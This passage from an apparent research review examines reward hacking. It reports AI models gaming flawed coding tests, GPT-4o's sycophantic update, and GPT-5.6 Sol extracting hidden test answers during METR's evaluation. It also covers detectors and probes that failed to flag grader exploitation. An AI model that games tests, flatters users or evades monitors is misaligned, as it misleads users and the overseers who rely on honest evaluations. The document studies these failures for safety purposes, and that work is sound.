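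The false positives were concentrated on problems that could be identified in advance. Before training, the study sampled 16 programs per problem from the base model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. That count correlated at 0.80 with the amount of reward that later went to false positives, and at 0.79 after accounting for difficulty. The share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on the problems this check flagged than on the others.

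A small average effect could still mask a larger one on problems with leaky tests. The first model did improve less on new problems of this kind when its training tests were leaky. But this result was also exploratory, and the other two models didn't clearly reproduce it. One showed a possible effect in the opposite direction, and there was too little data on the other to tell.

The finding of little harm therefore applies to small models, short programs and 400 training steps. A more capable model might learn a strategy that works across many weak test suites, just as the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments learned strategies that smaller networks did not.

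### Remedies and where they failed

A KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no better than stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the grader's score without measurably raising the gold score, widening the gap between the two. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

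Correcting for a known bias also had mixed results, and it leaves other shortcuts available to the model. In the experiments without a separate reward model, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but it didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Fresh comparisons should help more, because they show the grader the kinds of answer that the student now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, would raise the gain in gold score by βd log k. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

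Researchers can also combine several reward models in an *ensemble*, or mark down answers whose quality is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. But like agreement between teachers, neither method can reveal an error that all the models share.

Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment on sycophancy by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N sampling. The result supports the basic idea of penalising agreement, but it doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' claim that their smaller, calculated penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training.

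For the first model in the leaky-suite study, the original tests overstated performance by 8.4 points. Switching to the extra tests removed this inflation but improved the model's real ability only slightly, if at all. It may be hard to use language models to find the remaining bugs, because the two frontier models the study examined were weak at recognising their own false positives.

A developer could also try to detect when a student has started to exploit the grader, without changing the grader itself. Pan and colleagues compared each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network and flagged large differences. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time on a traffic task but only 45% of the time on the COVID task, where guessing would score 50%. Every detector they report fell below 60% on at least one task.

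Wen and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise incorrect programs. An earlier probe of this kind had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. The new probe did little better than chance on the model that had learned to get past its grader through ordinary training.

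## What has been observed in deployed and frontier systems

Evidence about deployed models comes from audits of tests, outside evaluations, and developers' accounts of their own failures. Outsiders can't train a commercial chatbot twice and change only the grader, as researchers can with a model in an experiment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

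In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality and relied too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

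Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the theory of sycophancy shows how such changes can do harm in combination. Training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers earn more reward than correcting ones, and rarer if they earn less. As an invented example, since OpenAI published no numbers, suppose agreeing answers score 0.15 less than correcting ones, and each of two changes raises the score of agreeing answers by 0.1. With either change alone, agreeing answers still score 0.05 less, so training makes agreement rarer. With both changes, they score 0.05 more, so training makes agreement more common.

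The account matches the theory in two other ways. The people who clicked the buttons had also written the prompts, which is the situation where shared false beliefs should matter most. The usual measurements also didn't reveal the problem. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so the clicks were part of both the reward and the test. A model that had learned to please the people clicking would do well whether or not its answers had improved.

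Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later said this decision was wrong.

OpenAI's causal explanation is still a conjecture. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

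The rollback is the closest thing to a control. The behaviour appeared with the update and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old version, so the update as a whole was very probably responsible. To find out how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it. Neither account mentions such a run or reports how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. Both accounts compare the update with the previous release, not the base policy, so they don't measure amplification in the strict sense. Outsiders can't check the description of the reward signals, though a company has little reason to invent an admission that it overrode its own testers.

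### Biases that raters share

Developers also pay people to compare answers, and these raters may share biases of their own. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who work under sustained stress come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. If a share f of comparisons comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of preferring such an answer from p₀ to p₀ + δ, the reward model learns from an average preference of

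$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose raters would normally be equally likely to choose either of two answers, but 20% of the comparisons come from stressed raters, and stress makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose one particular answer. The average preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. Even with this small advantage, at an optimisation pressure of β = 10, a student whose base policy was equally likely to give either answer would give the favoured one 77% of the time.

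As with raters' bias towards agreement, collecting more comparisons won't remove this shift. Shared working conditions also reduce the amount of independent evidence. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Their judgements are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters, so the shift is harder to measure accurately.

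Checking whether raters agree doesn't expose a bias they share and can even hide it. Two independent raters who are each undecided about a pair of answers agree half the time. If stress makes both of them 65% likely to choose the validating answer, they agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), and the labels look more reliable. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same raters has the same weakness, because a reward model that has learned their bias predicts those comparisons better than one that hasn't. Li and Cai's result about teachers with a common error also applies here.

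Shared errors survive these checks as a matter of arithmetic, but it is unknown whether stress produces such errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data from raters. The published evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, which are different jobs, though the same vendors sometimes organise them. Nobody has measured the correlation between preference raters, and the 0.1 figure is only an illustration.

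One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more disturbing material. Testing this requires developers' private records, and even a trend in those records could have another cause, such as a change in the mix of prompts. Other predictions concern the models' answers. If raters' stress is responsible, the extra validation should appear mainly in answers about grief, abuse or loneliness, whereas training for general friendliness should make all answers warmer. The proposed pilot study would look for this pattern in three successive versions of an open model, using 200 prompts, but it would test only whether the measurements work. Establishing the cause would require rater records or controlled experiments, and any experiment that deliberately stressed raters would need ethical review.

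### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Automatic tests can misjudge the same answer every time they run. The best-documented examples come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. The model is given a problem report and the code, and hidden tests from the original fix determine whether its own fix passes. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

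The screening missed many faulty problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so this figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of judges checked all 500 and flagged 23% for tests that demand more than the problem specifies, but rated two thirds of those cases as mild.

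In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had counted 249. The faults are of four main kinds:

| Fault | What happens | Grader's error |
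|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail, such as a function name, that the task never mentions | False negative |
| Underspecified task | The tests check for behaviour that the task leaves out | False negative |
| Misleading task | A model that follows the description fails the tests | False negative |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete fix passes | False positive |

Either kind of error reduces Youden's index J.

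Most of the faults in both audits are false negatives. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. In the February audit, nearly all the faults were tests of the first two kinds. But that audit sampled tasks that models fail, and a task that accepts wrong fixes is less likely to be in such a sample because it is easier to pass. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how common false positives are.

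The estimate for SWE-bench Pro may also be low. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. Those 480 tasks are about two thirds of the benchmark, although some of the repairs may have fixed only minor problems.

A model can pass an unfair test because it has seen the original fix during pretraining. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

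### From benchmarks to training data

The two OpenAI audits cover tests used to compare finished models. They only suggest what the tests used in training are like, and they can't show how faulty tests affect a student. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions for open training data. They audited SWE-Gym, a training set built from software projects in much the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix. A suspected fault counted only if one of the models could write a reasonable alternative fix that failed the test when run.

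Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had such a test. The faults were most common among tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter base model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks but has almost no effect on training, because under GRPO a group of outputs that all fail doesn't affect training anyway. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 17% of the sample and produced 20% of the groups that did affect training.

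One of those tasks asked for a warning message without giving its text, but the hidden test required the exact wording used in the original fix. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed. Four of the others failed solely because of their wording. GRPO therefore rewarded the student for matching wording that the task had not specified.

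Zhang and colleagues then trained the base model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. The students trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. On a separate set of development tasks, the students trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% accuracy after 30 training steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. Removing only the tasks that were never solved gave no overall gain.

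This experiment is the strongest evidence here that natural faults in a real training set can harm a student. However, it covers only one small model, and the audited set also contained more hard tasks that the student could learn from, so faulty tests were not the only difference between the two sets. The benchmarks used for scoring also contain faults, which Zhang and colleagues assume affect all the students alike.

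The same audit found many false positives, but it is less clear whether they did harm. Of 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests on the audited tasks, 26% were wrong, and the auditors couldn't tell whether another 37% were correct. J is positive whenever wrong fixes are rarer among those that pass than among those that fail. This is very likely here, since the auditors had removed the tests they knew to reject correct fixes. The student can therefore still improve overall, even if some accepted mistakes spread.

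Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference to the students' scores. This agrees with the small effect in the *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* experiments, but the evidence is weak because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong fixes. A student that wrote fewer wrong fixes might therefore not score higher.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked data that developers had used to train two open coding models. The developers kept recordings of an agent's work only if its fix passed the tests, then trained the models to imitate those recordings. An automated review judged 6.9% of 873 fixes in one set and 5.4% of 485 in the other to be wrong. The tests had passed these fixes, so the models were taught to imitate them as if they were correct. Language models made all these judgements, and a second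 model judged a larger share of the first set to be wrong. Rajan didn't test whether the errors affected the trained models.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In the cases so far, the graders were wrong about the answers, but a model can also pass by breaking the rules of the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

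METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, encountered a larger version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

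| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The model and its attempts were the same in every row, so the 24-fold difference between the first and last estimates comes entirely from the scoring rule. In this respect the comparison is cleaner than the GPT-4o case. A grader that looked only at the results would have greatly overrated the model's ability to do the tasks as METR intended.

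METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

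The measurement doesn't show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Training against flawed tests is a plausible cause, because it rewards any method that passes. But METR evaluated a finished model, and showing that reinforcement learning amplified cheating would require running the base policy on the same tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Comparisons with other models don't isolate the cause either, because the models differ in many other ways.

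METR's evaluation was also not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the access and some of the information, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential material and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, because training made wrong answers harder to catch. A lower rate of detected cheating would therefore be good news only if the evaluators had another way to check that they weren't missing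 more of it.
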